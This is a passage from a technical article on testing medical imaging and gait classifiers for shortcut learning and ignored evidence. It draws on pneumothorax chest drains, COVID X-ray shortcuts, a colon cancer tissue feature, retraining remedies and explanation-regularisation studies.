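| Ankle sign only | 20 | 8 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| All | 200 | 179 | 89.5% | 84% to 93% |

The model misses 12 of the 20 legs without the knee sign, even though its overall sensitivity is a respectable 89.5 per cent. The failure would be even harder to see in a full test of 600 legs from all four classes. At a sensitivity of 95 per cent, the model would have missed only one of the 20 legs, and the 11 extra errors would lower its overall accuracy by less than two percentage points. Many studies are too small to distinguish a change of that size from chance, as removing the horizontal forces in GaitRec showed.

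The interval for the 20 legs is wide, but it still supports a conclusion because its upper limit of 61 per cent is far below the other group's lower limit of 91 per cent. If there had been only four discordant legs, two of them recognised, the interval would have run from 15 to 85 per cent and the hospital would have learned almost nothing.

### Finding and testing discordant patients

A team first needs a rule for each sign, such as how far the foot must point down and for how much of the stance phase. It should set these rules before looking at the model's answers. Otherwise it may call a leg discordant because the model got it wrong, which would make the model look worse than it is.

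The diagnosis also has to come from something other than the two signs. In the cerebral palsy study, the rules calculate the labels from the knee and ankle, so a leg without the usual knee sign may get a different label. That would leave few or no discordant legs in the test data. Clinicians would need to diagnose the legs from the full examination instead.

Some legs may show the reverse discordance, a straight knee without a downward-pointing foot. A model that relies on the knee may wrongly classify them as true equinus. The team should count these false alarms too, since a model can improve its sensitivity just by choosing true equinus more often.

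Discordant patients may have milder disease that is hard to recognise from any region, so poor results in them do not prove that the ignored region would have helped. The team can check by having clinicians, or a second model that uses the ankle, classify the same 20 legs. If they recognise disease in 18, the ankle holds evidence that the first model missed. If they recognise it in only eight, as the first model did, using the ankle would probably not solve the problem.

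A fair comparison also needs groups with a similar mix of cases. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that apparent gaps between patient groups can reflect differences in their findings and labels, so it samples the same combination of findings and labels for every demographic group. A gait team could similarly match legs by age, walking speed and severity.

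### Pneumothorax with and without a chest drain

The best-documented clinical example comes from chest X-rays. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and radiologists look for the thin line that marks the lung's edge. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Patients with a pneumothorax but no drain are discordant cases for a model that relies on the drain.

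Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a convolutional network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain, and then recorded whether each pneumothorax image in the test set showed a drain. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The network therefore performed worse on untreated pneumothorax, which can be fatal.

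The paper reports that 80 per cent of pneumothorax cases had a drain, which does not quite fit these figures. If both groups were compared with the same images of patients without pneumothorax, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of 0.94 and 0.77. That average is 0.91 if 80 per cent of cases had a drain, and matches the reported 0.87 if about 60 per cent did. The share does not affect the gap between the groups, but it does affect the overall AUC, so the same network would have had a lower overall AUC at a hospital with fewer drains in its test data.

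Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the problem without a radiologist. They used a standard clustering algorithm to group the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features, then compared groups with high and low error rates. Drains appeared in 17 per cent of the high-error group and 84 per cent of the low-error group. The method failed to separate the important subgroups in a set of bone X-rays, so a team cannot rely on it to find every kind of discordant patient.

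### Newer models, same weakness

Recent studies have repeated the comparison with foundation models, which developers train on large, broad datasets and then adapt to particular tasks. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on 4,758 X-rays, half of which showed a pneumothorax. The best model had an overall AUC of 0.964. The researchers then looked at the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces, 457 with a drain and 138 without.

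The most sensitive model recognised 96.7 per cent of these small pneumothoraces when a drain was present. When there was no drain, all eight models did no better than guessing if the researchers trained only a final layer on top of them. Retraining the whole model helped somewhat, and MedImageInsights, one of the medical models, reached 72 per cent. All the pneumothoraces were small, so their size is unlikely to explain the difference.

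In the same data, a drain was visible in 74 per cent of the images with a pneumothorax and 11 per cent of those without. A rule based only on the drain would therefore classify 81 per cent of the images correctly, so a model could have high average accuracy while making very little use of the lung.

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models that learn by matching images with text. They used a score based on precision and recall, adjusted for how common the disease is. Five of the models scored between 0.09 and 0.30 higher on images with drains than on images without them. CXR-CLIP did not, but it had performed close to chance on pneumothorax in another dataset, so its result is weak evidence that it doesn't rely on drains.

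In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a final layer trained on one of those six models. They found a much smaller gap, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The gap may be smaller partly because of how the images were grouped. Their table also divides the images without pneumothorax by whether they contain a drain. If the drain group's AUC compares only images that contain a drain, the drain cannot help the model tell them apart, so a small gap between the groups would not show that the model ignores drains.

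A more revealing test compares patients who have a pneumothorax but no drain with patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax. A model that relies on the drain would tend to give the second group higher pneumothorax scores, and its AUC could fall below 0.5.

The result also depends on knowing which patients have a drain. Pedersen and colleagues used manual labels for the images with pneumothorax and automatic labels for the rest. They inspected five of the images themselves and found a drain in three that the software had labelled as drain-free. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) reports a drain detector with 100 per cent sensitivity and 97.1 per cent accuracy on manually labelled images. However, the manual labels for this collection cover only images with pneumothorax, so those figures do not measure how well the detector works on the others. Software can help a team find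 candidates for the discordant group, but a person should confirm them.

Discordant patients may also be more common in one group than in another. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that a pneumothorax model performed differently for men and women. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers made chest drains equally common in both sexes.

### Reaching a verdict

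The team should decide in advance how much loss it would accept in discordant patients. The limit depends on the harm a missed case would do, so it should be stricter for an untreated pneumothorax than for a gait pattern that a specialist will review anyway. With a limit of ten percentage points, the rule could be:

- **Harmless redundancy:** the confidence interval for the loss of sensitivity lies entirely below ten points, and false alarms stay within a similar limit.
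- **Missed evidence:** the interval lies entirely above ten points, and clinicians or a model that uses the region do clearly better on the same patients.
- **Too few discordant patients to tell:** the interval includes ten points.

In the invented example, the loss is 55 points, with an interval from about 33 to 73. If clinicians recognise most of the 20 legs from the ankle, the model has missed evidence there. If they do no better than the model, it still has a weakness that its users need to know about, but using the ankle would not fix it.

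It takes far more patients to show that a region is harmless to ignore. If the model had recognised 19 of the 20 discordant legs, its sensitivity would have been 95 per cent in both groups, but the confidence interval would still have included a loss of up to about 19 percentage points. With 57 of 60 recognised, that limit would fall to about nine points. If one in ten legs with true equinus is discordant, as in the example, finding 60 discordant legs would take about 600 legs with true equinus, and the 2023 study had 129.

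A hospital can collect discordant patients from several laboratories, or search for them specifically rather than rely on a random sample. This enriched sample can be used to estimate sensitivity within the group, but the hospital would need a separate, representative sample to learn how common these patients are. The Austrian studies report no results for discordant legs in true equinus, so there are still too few such legs to tell whether ignoring the ankle matters.

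## Judging a region that no clinician expected

A model may also rely on a region that no clinician marked as relevant. Once developers have confirmed this, they need to find out why the region helps the model. The region may contain a shortcut, such as a trace of the patients' age or the hospital's equipment. It may be a suppressor, which helps the model interpret another region. Or it may show a sign of the disease that clinicians have not yet learned to recognise.

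A confounder is a factor other than the disease that differs between the patient groups and also affects the region. Age is a common one. Comparing groups with the same mix of ages, or correcting the data for age, helps tell the three explanations apart.

| Test | Shortcut | Suppressor | Unfamiliar sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the region alone predict the label in the original data? | Yes | Hardly or not at all | Usually |
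| Does it still do so after matching for the confounder? | Hardly or not at all | Hardly or not at all | Usually |
| Does it improve a model that already has the other regions, after matching? | No | Yes | Yes, unless it is redundant |
| Does it still help at another hospital? | Often not | Yes, if the regions are related in the same way there | Yes |

A sensible order is to match or adjust for confounders, test the model at another site, edit the region and watch the output, and then check whether people can learn the sign. Matching can come first because it needs no new patients. Teaching people the sign takes specialists' time, so it makes sense only for a region that has passed the other tests.

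### Matching or adjusting for confounders

*Demographic Shortcuts Account for Most of the Apparent Accuracy* (Wang, Xia and Zhang, 2026), an audit of gait-based diagnosis, shows how much of a model's accuracy can come from confounders. The audit used five-minute walking recordings of 63 people from a public collection: 16 healthy controls, 15 people with Parkinson's disease, 19 with Huntington's disease and 13 with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerves that control the muscles. The controls had a median age of 35, compared with 47 for Huntington's disease, 62 for ALS and 68 for Parkinson's disease.

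The researchers calculated 37 features of each person's walking rhythm. Nine, such as average stride duration, depend directly on walking speed. The other 28 describe how much the steps vary, how they follow one another and how the left side differs from the right. They tested each person with a model trained on the other 62 people, and averaged the AUC over the four groups.

| Input to the model | People | AUC |
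|---|---|---|
| All 37 gait features | 63 | 0.832 |
| 28 features, without the nine that depend on speed | 63 | 0.755 |
| All 37 features, adjusted for age and walking speed | 63 | 0.756 |
| Age and walking speed only | 63 | 0.743 |
| Age, sex, height, weight and body mass index only | 63 | 0.812 |
| All 37 features, groups matched for age | 28 | 0.791 |
| 28 features, groups matched for age | 28 | 0.585 |

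Removing the nine features lowered the model's performance by 0.077, just under a quarter of its margin above chance. The comparison with body measurements is more damaging, because a model with no gait data did almost as well as the full gait model. In the matched groups, the 28 features were no longer clearly better than chance (confidence interval 0.443 to 0.715).

Age cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the model with all 37 features still reached 0.791 after age matching. Most of its remaining accuracy seems to have come from speed-dependent features. Slow walking can itself be a symptom of these diseases, so the researchers may have removed some real evidence of disease along with the confounder. They acknowledge that their data cannot fully separate the two. The matched groups had only seven people each, so the last two figures in the table are very uncertain.

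Huntington's disease was an exception. Adjusting for age and speed lowered the AUC for recognising it only slightly, from 0.812 to 0.804. The model relied mainly on irregular steps, which are a known sign of the disease.

A relevance map might not have raised suspicion about the other groups. Wang and colleagues compared the model's most important features with published descriptions of each disease, and 37 of the 41 they could check changed in the expected direction. A shortcut can therefore involve features that clinicians expect, so the same audit is worth running on those too.

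The baseline also needs a suitable type of model. The researchers first gave the body measurements to a random forest, which reached only 0.751. A simpler linear model reached 0.812 with the same data. If they had stopped at the random forest, the gait model's advantage would have looked much larger.

Matching and adjustment only deal with recorded confounders. If nobody noted which camera or sensor was used for each patient, the team cannot match on it.

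### Testing at another site

Testing a classifier at a new site may expose confounders that nobody recorded, because they are unlikely to correlate with the diagnosis in the same way everywhere. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, many groups trained networks to detect the disease on chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained one such network. Their positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and their negative images from a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore helped to separate the classes.

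The network performed well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. The researchers then trained a network on the Spanish images, where the positive and negative cases came from the same region. It also did well on images from its own sources and poorly on images from elsewhere. Simpler models had the same problem.

Other researchers later looked for shortcuts in the datasets themselves. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes "shortcut detectives", models that respond only to one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a model can tell positive cases from negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated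 by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, such as differences in how patients were positioned.

A model that uses a shortcut can also pass a test at another site if the same confounder exists there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both sites, a network could use sex as a clue at both. Some of the performance that the networks kept in Spain may therefore have come from clues unrelated to the lungs.

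The gait audit found a similar problem. Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis on 110 other people, 63 with Parkinson's disease and 47 controls of similar age. The gait model performed well, with an AUC of 0.828, but walking speed alone reached 0.746, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero (−0.023 to 0.189). The gait features may add something to speed, but the sample was too small to show it. A model trained on the first collection also did fairly well on the second, with an AUC of 0.793, perhaps because people with Parkinson's disease walked more slowly than controls in both.

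### Editing the region and watching the output

Developers will already have replaced the region once to check the relevance map. To identify the cue, they now need more specific edits that each change only one property.

Relevance maps often highlighted the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped these letters between a positive and a negative image. The odds of COVID-19 that the network gave rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell to less than 1/250 of their previous value for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the odds much less. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually appeared in the positive cases, also raised the odds. The letters and the shoulders can't be signs of infection, so this is strong evidence that the network used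 shortcuts, although each figure comes from a single demonstration.

Editing an image shows which region a model uses but not why that region predicts the label. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained to detect lipstick in photographs of faces. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered its accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, but replacing the eyes lowered it by 27. The network might have learned that people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

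Some findings are too complex to cut and paste. A generative model can instead produce a counterfactual image, showing how the same patient's scan might look with a finding added or removed. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) removed the signs of COVID-19 from X-rays but kept the marks that identified the hospital, and the classifier still reported COVID-19. The same problem occurred when the signs of a collapsed lung were removed but the chest drain was left in place.

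The image generator can learn the same false associations as the classifier. Because drains and collapsed lungs often occur together, a generator prompted to remove the collapsed lung may also remove the drain, and the test would miss the shortcut. Pérez-García and colleagues prevented this by marking one area that had to change and another that had to stay the same. This works only if the two findings are in different parts of the image.

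*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested four X-ray models by adding one disease at a time to normal images. Each addition also raised the predicted probability of other diseases. Even in the least affected model, an added lung mass raised the predictions for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points. The researchers concluded that the models tend to treat any sign of illness as evidence for every disease.

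That conclusion is probably right in part, but the edits were imperfect. Two radiologists, who had no real images for comparison, judged 93 per cent of 800 edited images realistic. For most of the other conditions, they also saw an enlarged heart in 35 to 50 per cent of the images, although the edits were not meant to add one. A model that reported an enlarged heart in those images may have been correct. Some diseases also occur together in real patients, so a higher estimate for one after the other is added is not always a mistake.

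Counterfactual images can also reveal cues that nobody thought to test. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) trained each classifier, then trained an image generator to preserve that classifier's decisions, so the generator had to learn the visual properties that affected the classifier's output. The software then changed one property at a time, and a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists discussed what each change might mean.

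The team applied this to eight tasks and found both familiar and unexpected cues. An enlarged heart made a chest X-ray more likely to be classified as abnormal, as a clinician would expect, but so did underexposure of the image. Eye make-up made a prediction of low haemoglobin more likely, probably because women are more likely both to wear make-up and to be anaemic. The researchers also found differences between men's and women's retinas that they had not seen described before. They present their explanations as hypotheses, since the method cannot establish what causes a visual difference.

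### Teaching the sign to people

A feature found in colon cancer has been investigated further than most. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict deaths from stage II and III colorectal cancer using microscope slides of tumours, without marking which parts of the slides mattered. Established factors, such as the tumour's grade and how far it had spread, explained only 18 per cent of the variation in the network's risk scores.

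To find out what else the network was using, the researchers used another network to sort small image patches into 200 groups by visual similarity. The amounts of each group in a patient's slides explained 73 to 80 per cent of the variation in risk scores. The highest-scoring group had an average score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next group. Its patches showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells close to fat cells, which the researchers called the tumour-adipose feature.

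The feature might have predicted survival only because it reflected how deeply the tumour had grown. A tumour that has grown through the bowel wall often reaches the fat outside it, and doctors already use the depth of growth to judge the outlook. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis among tumours in the same depth category, and the feature still predicted survival.

Five people, two of them specialists in tissue pathology, then learned to recognise the feature in image patches. L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, next tested whether pathologists could use it on whole cases. The test took place at a hospital in Italy, whereas the original slides came from Austria. Two pathologists studied examples, practised on archived cases, and then scored the slides of 258 other patients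 through an ordinary microscope without knowing their outcomes.

| Stage | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training the network | 3,652 cases | The network learned to give each case a risk score |
| Testing the network | 1,239 and 738 further cases | AUC for five-year survival: 0.70 and 0.69 |
| Testing the feature alone, measured by computer | The same cases | AUC: 0.66 and 0.68 |
| Teaching people to recognise it | 200 image patches | 87.0% to 95.5% correct |
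| Scoring by two pathologists | 258 new patients | 90% agreement on whether the feature was widespread (kappa 0.69) |
| Comparing the scores with survival | The same 258 patients | Death rate 1.87 times as high if widespread (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85) |

The last row compares widespread cases with those where the pathologists did not see the feature, after adjusting for cancer stage. Within four years, 34 of the 63 patients with the widespread feature (54 per cent) had died, compared with 60 of the other 195 (31 per cent). Patients with the feature in only one or a few places did no worse than those without it. Using all four levels of the scale, the pathologists agreed in just 72 per cent of cases, so the distinction between widespread and everything else seems the most useful.

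The feature predicted survival in new patients at another hospital when people scored it without the network. This is good evidence that the network had found a real sign. Still, the study involved only two pathologists, and several of its authors had worked on the original network.

Later work suggests that the original definition may have been too broad. Pathologists in Germany had independently described a similar sign, in which tumour cells touch fat cells with no other tissue in between. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, found this direct contact in 66.9 per cent of the original study's example patches. Among 138 cancers without direct contact, about a third had the tumour-adipose feature, but these patients did not have significantly worse outcomes than the rest. Direct contact may therefore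 be the part of the feature that matters, though a comparison of this size could miss a moderate effect.

In *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, a separate network linked a similar mixture of fat and inflammatory cells to cancer spreading to the lymph nodes. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, supports the link between direct contact of cancer cells with fat cells and a poor outlook. All the studies it combined used data from past patients, so it is still unknown whether using this sign to choose treatment would help patients.

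Being able to learn a sign does not prove that it comes from the disease, since people can easily learn to spot a chest drain too. The colon cancer result is convincing because the feature also held up after adjustment and at a second hospital. Conversely, a real sign may be too subtle or too spread out for people to see, so failing to learn it would not show that the model is wrong.

### An undecided case: recognising sex from gait

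Sometimes the available evidence fits all three explanations. In *Explaining Automated Gender Classification from Human Gait*, Horst, Slijepcevic and colleagues (2022) trained a convolutional network to distinguish 34 healthy women from 28 healthy men in the GaitRec collection by the forces under their feet. The network was right 83.3 per cent of the time, compared with 54.8 per cent for always answering "female".

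The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to find the most relevant regions, then compared them with a group-difference map and with earlier studies of men's and women's gait. The regions in the forward and backward force differed significantly between the sexes, but those in the vertical and sideways forces did not. Earlier studies had reported a difference at the first vertical peak. The regions in the sideways force are the hardest to explain because neither comparison supports them.

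The sideways force could be a shortcut based on body size, because the men weighed almost 16 kilograms more on average. It could be a suppressor that helps the network correct for differences in how people walk. It could also be a real difference between the sexes that the study was too small to detect. If men and women differed by half a standard deviation at some point on the curve, the expected t-value with these group sizes would be about 2, which is borderline for a single point and below the stricter threshold needed to test the whole curve.

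The relevance map may also be misleading, because several of the highlighted regions are peaks and layer-wise relevance propagation can favour large values. The accuracy figure is somewhat uncertain too. Each person contributed five recordings, and the two-page paper does not say whether the researchers kept all five together when they divided the data for testing. If they did not, the network could have scored well partly by recognising individuals.

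A larger study could settle the question by matching men and women for weight, height and walking speed, and keeping each person's recordings together. If the sideways force still predicted sex by itself, including at another laboratory, it would probably reflect a real difference. If it helped only in combination with the other forces, it would be a suppressor. If it no longer helped at all, body size or walking speed would probably explain the original result.

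## Deciding whether to make the model use the expected regions

Retraining changes more than how the model uses the region that caused the concern, so a team needs a better reason to retrain than an unsatisfying relevance map. The list below orders the seven main responses to a mismatch from least to most intrusive.

| Response | What the team changes | Finding that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | Nothing, apart from telling users about the mismatch | Ignoring the region is harmless |
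| Rescale the inputs | The numerical range of each signal | The model misses evidence in a signal with small values |
| Add discordant patients | The mix of training cases | The model misses evidence, and enough such patients exist |
| Hide the dominant region | Part of the input in some training cases | The model misses evidence, but discordant patients are scarce |
| Train a second model | A new model learns from what the first ignored | The ignored region predicts the diagnosis well by itself |
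| Penalise relevance in marked places | The quantity that training minimises | The model uses a confirmed shortcut in a known place |
| Build a detector for each sign | The whole design | The model still misses evidence after simpler remedies |

If there are too few discordant patients for a verdict, the team should collect more before it retrains anything.

Harmless redundancy may not justify a remedy, because it causes no errors and a remedy can introduce some. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart on X-rays from two collections. When sick and healthy patients came equally from both collections, an ordinary network reached an AUC of 0.93. Training on images with scrambled edges, to direct the network to the chest, lowered the AUC to 0.90. Another method, which trained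 the network to respond to the full image as it did to the scrambled one, lowered it to 0.63.

An unexpected region can also be worth keeping. If a team penalised the model for using a suppressor because clinicians saw nothing in it, the model would lose the accuracy that the suppressor adds.

### The case for using more regions anyway

A region may be redundant in the test patients but useful later, when a recording is noisy, a signal is missing or the model moves to a new site. The first two-region example shows how using both regions could help, by comparing a model that uses only A with one that weights A and B equally. In this comparison, added noise has the same spread as the normal variation within each group, and the midpoint between the groups replaces any missing value.

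| Model | AUC as trained | Noise in A | A missing | Noise in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| A and B equally | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Using both regions lowers performance by 0.01 in ordinary conditions but prevents a much larger drop if A fails. It also reduces the effect of systematic errors. Suppose a new laboratory places its markers differently, which raises every value of A by one standard deviation. With a cut-off midway between the groups, false alarms rise from 16 to 50 per cent for the model that uses only A, and from 17 to 34 per cent for the model that uses both regions.

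However, faults in B can affect the second model but not the first. Using both regions makes sense when nobody knows which signal will fail, but not when the added region is the less reliable of the two.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a network trained on an artificial task that combined measurements of flowers and breast tumours. The network's accuracy fell from 92 to 81 per cent when the researchers removed the four flower measurements from the test data. A gait laboratory can run a similar check by deleting each signal in turn, or adding realistic noise to it, before deciding whether it needs a more robust model.

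### Changing the training data

The simplest change is to rescale the inputs. In the study by Slijepcevic and colleagues, this made the horizontal forces appear in the relevance maps. The team should calculate one range per signal from the whole training set, because rescaling each patient's curve separately would erase differences in size between patients, such as how far the foot points down.

Adding discordant patients is more direct, since a model that relies on the knee is penalised for its errors on legs that show only the ankle sign. If new patients are hard to find, the team can give more weight to those it already has. With 180 legs that show both signs and 20 that show only one, counting each of the 20 nine times gives the two groups equal influence. But repeated cases contain no new information, and the network may memorise them.

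Viviano and colleagues' experiment suggests how much a better mix of training patients can improve performance. When 90 per cent of the sick patients in training came from one collection and the test data reversed this pattern, the ordinary network's AUC was 0.70. The best method for directing it to a region raised this to 0.77. Balanced data gave the AUC of 0.93 mentioned above, but that test was also easier because it did not reverse the pattern.

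Weighting can also lower average accuracy. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) used photographs of skin lesions in which about half the harmless lesions, but none of the cancers, had a coloured patch beside them. Ordinary networks learned to treat the patch as a sign of a harmless lesion. A method that concentrates training on the group with the most errors raised the lowest group accuracy from 55.9 to 58.5 per cent, but average accuracy fell from 77.3 to 66.6 per cent.

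Hiding the dominant region during training doesn't require data from new patients. Developers replace the knee curve in some training cases, so the network has to rely on other regions and the ankle continues to receive a training signal. If they always use the same filler, such as a flat line, the network may learn to use the ankle only when that filler appears. It could still misclassify a discordant patient whose knee curve is present but misleading.

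A knee curve from a randomly chosen patient avoids this problem, but the developers have to limit how often they use it. In the two-region example, if they swap A this way in 10 per cent of training cases, the best linear classifier gives A and B nearly equal weights, and its AUC on ordinary patients is 0.91. If they swap A in half the cases, the classifier relies almost entirely on B, and the AUC falls to 0.88.

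Some teams instead hide everything outside an expected area. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) reports that masking the area around the lungs was not always best. The best mask depended on the network and on whether the aim was to identify particular abnormalities or screen for normal X-rays.

### Training a second model on what the first ignored

A team can also keep the original model and train another to rely on different evidence. Ross and colleagues found the inputs to which the first model was most sensitive, then penalised the next model for using them. They repeated this until accuracy fell or the explanations stopped changing. An expert could then choose among models that were similarly accurate for different reasons.

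In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) trained one model, removed the combinations of features it used, and then trained a second. When they trained two models in the usual way on a set of bird photographs, the less accurate model also made about 97 per cent of the other's mistakes. With the new method, the figure was about 85 per cent. Averaging the two models' scores also made the predictions more resistant to random noise. The researchers did not test the method on medical data.

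For true equinus, the second model could receive every signal except the sagittal knee angle. If the two models disagree about a leg, that leg may be discordant, and a clinician should look at it. Flagging the disagreement may be more useful than averaging the two predictions, because a very confident prediction from the knee model can outweigh a correct one from the ankle model. The team also has to check the second model for shortcuts.

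### Penalising relevance in the wrong place

Training minimises a number called the loss, which normally measures the errors in the model's predictions. Ross and colleagues added a penalty for sensitivity to inputs that an expert had marked as irrelevant:

Loss = −Σₙ log p(n, correct class) + λ₁ × Σₙ Σd [A(n, d) × g(n, d)]² + λ₂ × Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual classification loss, summed over the training cases n. In the second, A(n, d) is 1 if input point d is irrelevant in case n and 0 otherwise. The gradient g(n, d) is the rate at which the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes changes with that point. The third term keeps the model's weights θ small. Ross and colleagues usually set λ₁ to 1,000 to make the first two terms similar in size. At that setting, one irrelevant point with a gradient of 0.03 adds 0.9 to the loss, while a two-class prediction that gives each class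 a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69.

This penalty can discourage a model from using a region but cannot make it use one. Ross and colleagues did not reward large gradients in relevant places, because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. A team that wanted the true equinus model to use the ankle would have to penalise the knee, which is a genuine sign. The method is better suited to discouraging the use of a shortcut, provided the shortcut lies in a different place from the disease.

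Even then, it can harm patients. Heo and colleagues penalised sensitivity to the coloured patch in the skin photographs. They also combined the penalty with training on patches altered to cause as many errors as possible. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Harmless, no patch | Harmless, with patch | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 |
| Penalty | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 |
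| Penalty and altered patches | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 |

With the penalty alone, the network missed about 16 more cancers in every 100, although its average accuracy hardly changed. It seems mainly to have become more likely to call a lesion harmless. The mean of the first and last columns, which compare images without a patch, fell from about 68 to 65 per cent. The combined method raised this mean to 70 per cent but still missed more cancers than ordinary training did.

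Other researchers apply the penalty to the relevance map itself. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, used 15,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality. They penalized the share of strong relevance that fell outside the box for each finding. In one network, the share of all relevance inside the boxes rose from 0.140 to 0.625, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose only from 0.690 to 0.692. In three other networks, the F1 score changed by between −0.014 and +0.037.

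*Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports clearer gains in both accuracy and overlap with experts' outlines. Better overlap doesn't establish whether a network now uses different evidence or only produces a different map.

### The October 2026 brain tumour study

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) separately measured where the relevance fell and how faithful the map was. They used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, each slice showing a meningioma, glioma or pituitary tumour. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, in five rounds and kept each patient's slices together when they divided the data.

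The researchers trained one version of the network normally and another with an extra loss term that rewarded consistent Grad-CAM maps. The term encouraged the map of a flipped or cropped image to match the original map, flipped or cropped in the same way, more closely than it matched the maps of other images. They added this term to the classification loss with a weight of 0.25. Radiologists had outlined every tumour, but the researchers used the outlines only to score the finished maps.

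| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Maps whose highest point lay in the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of relevance inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Score for removing whole image regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

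The maps moved towards the tumours, but of the three measures of faithfulness, one improved, one worsened and one stayed the same. Results were also mixed within tumour types. For meningioma, the insertion score worsened from 0.96 to 0.90 while the deletion score improved from 0.69 to 0.41. Accuracy rose by less than the typical variation between rounds, so Akter and colleagues did not treat the rise as an improvement.

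Even after consistency training, almost two-thirds of the maps peaked outside the tumour. For pituitary tumours, only 12.67 per cent peaked inside, although the network classified 94.26 per cent of those slices correctly. It may have used other evidence, since earlier research had shown that cues outside the tumour, such as which slice of the brain someone chose to include, can predict the tumour types in this dataset.

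The study covers one dataset, one kind of network and one random starting point. The researchers did not measure the consistency they trained for. The three faithfulness scores test the maps' rankings, not how much the model relies on the tumour. A more direct test would be to erase the tumours and compare how much each network's output changes.

### How a map can move while the model's reliance stays the same

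A gradient penalty only discourages the model from responding to very small changes around the training cases. Suppose the legs in the training set have ankle angles of −20, −10 and 0 degrees. The model's score is flat around each of these values but rises by one point between each value and the next. The gradient is zero for every training leg, so there is no penalty, yet changing the angle from −20 to 0 still raises the score by two points. Heo and colleagues showed that the penalty removes this kind of dependence only if the model is very smooth, which can reduce its accuracy.

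With two classes, Ross and colleagues' penalty has another weakness. It is zero when the model gives both classes equal probability, even though a small change in the region could then reverse the diagnosis. This happens because the gradient in their formula equals (1 − 2p) times the slope of the model's underlying score, where p is the probability of one class.

Because the cells of a Grad-CAM map are wide, training can also shift relevance to a cell inside the tumour while that cell continues to respond to pixels outside it. The scoring rule may also let a model avoid the penalty while still using regions outside the tumour. Faruqui and Dubey's penalty excludes relevance below half the map's maximum, so any number of cells outside the box could be at 0.4 of the maximum without increasing the penalty.

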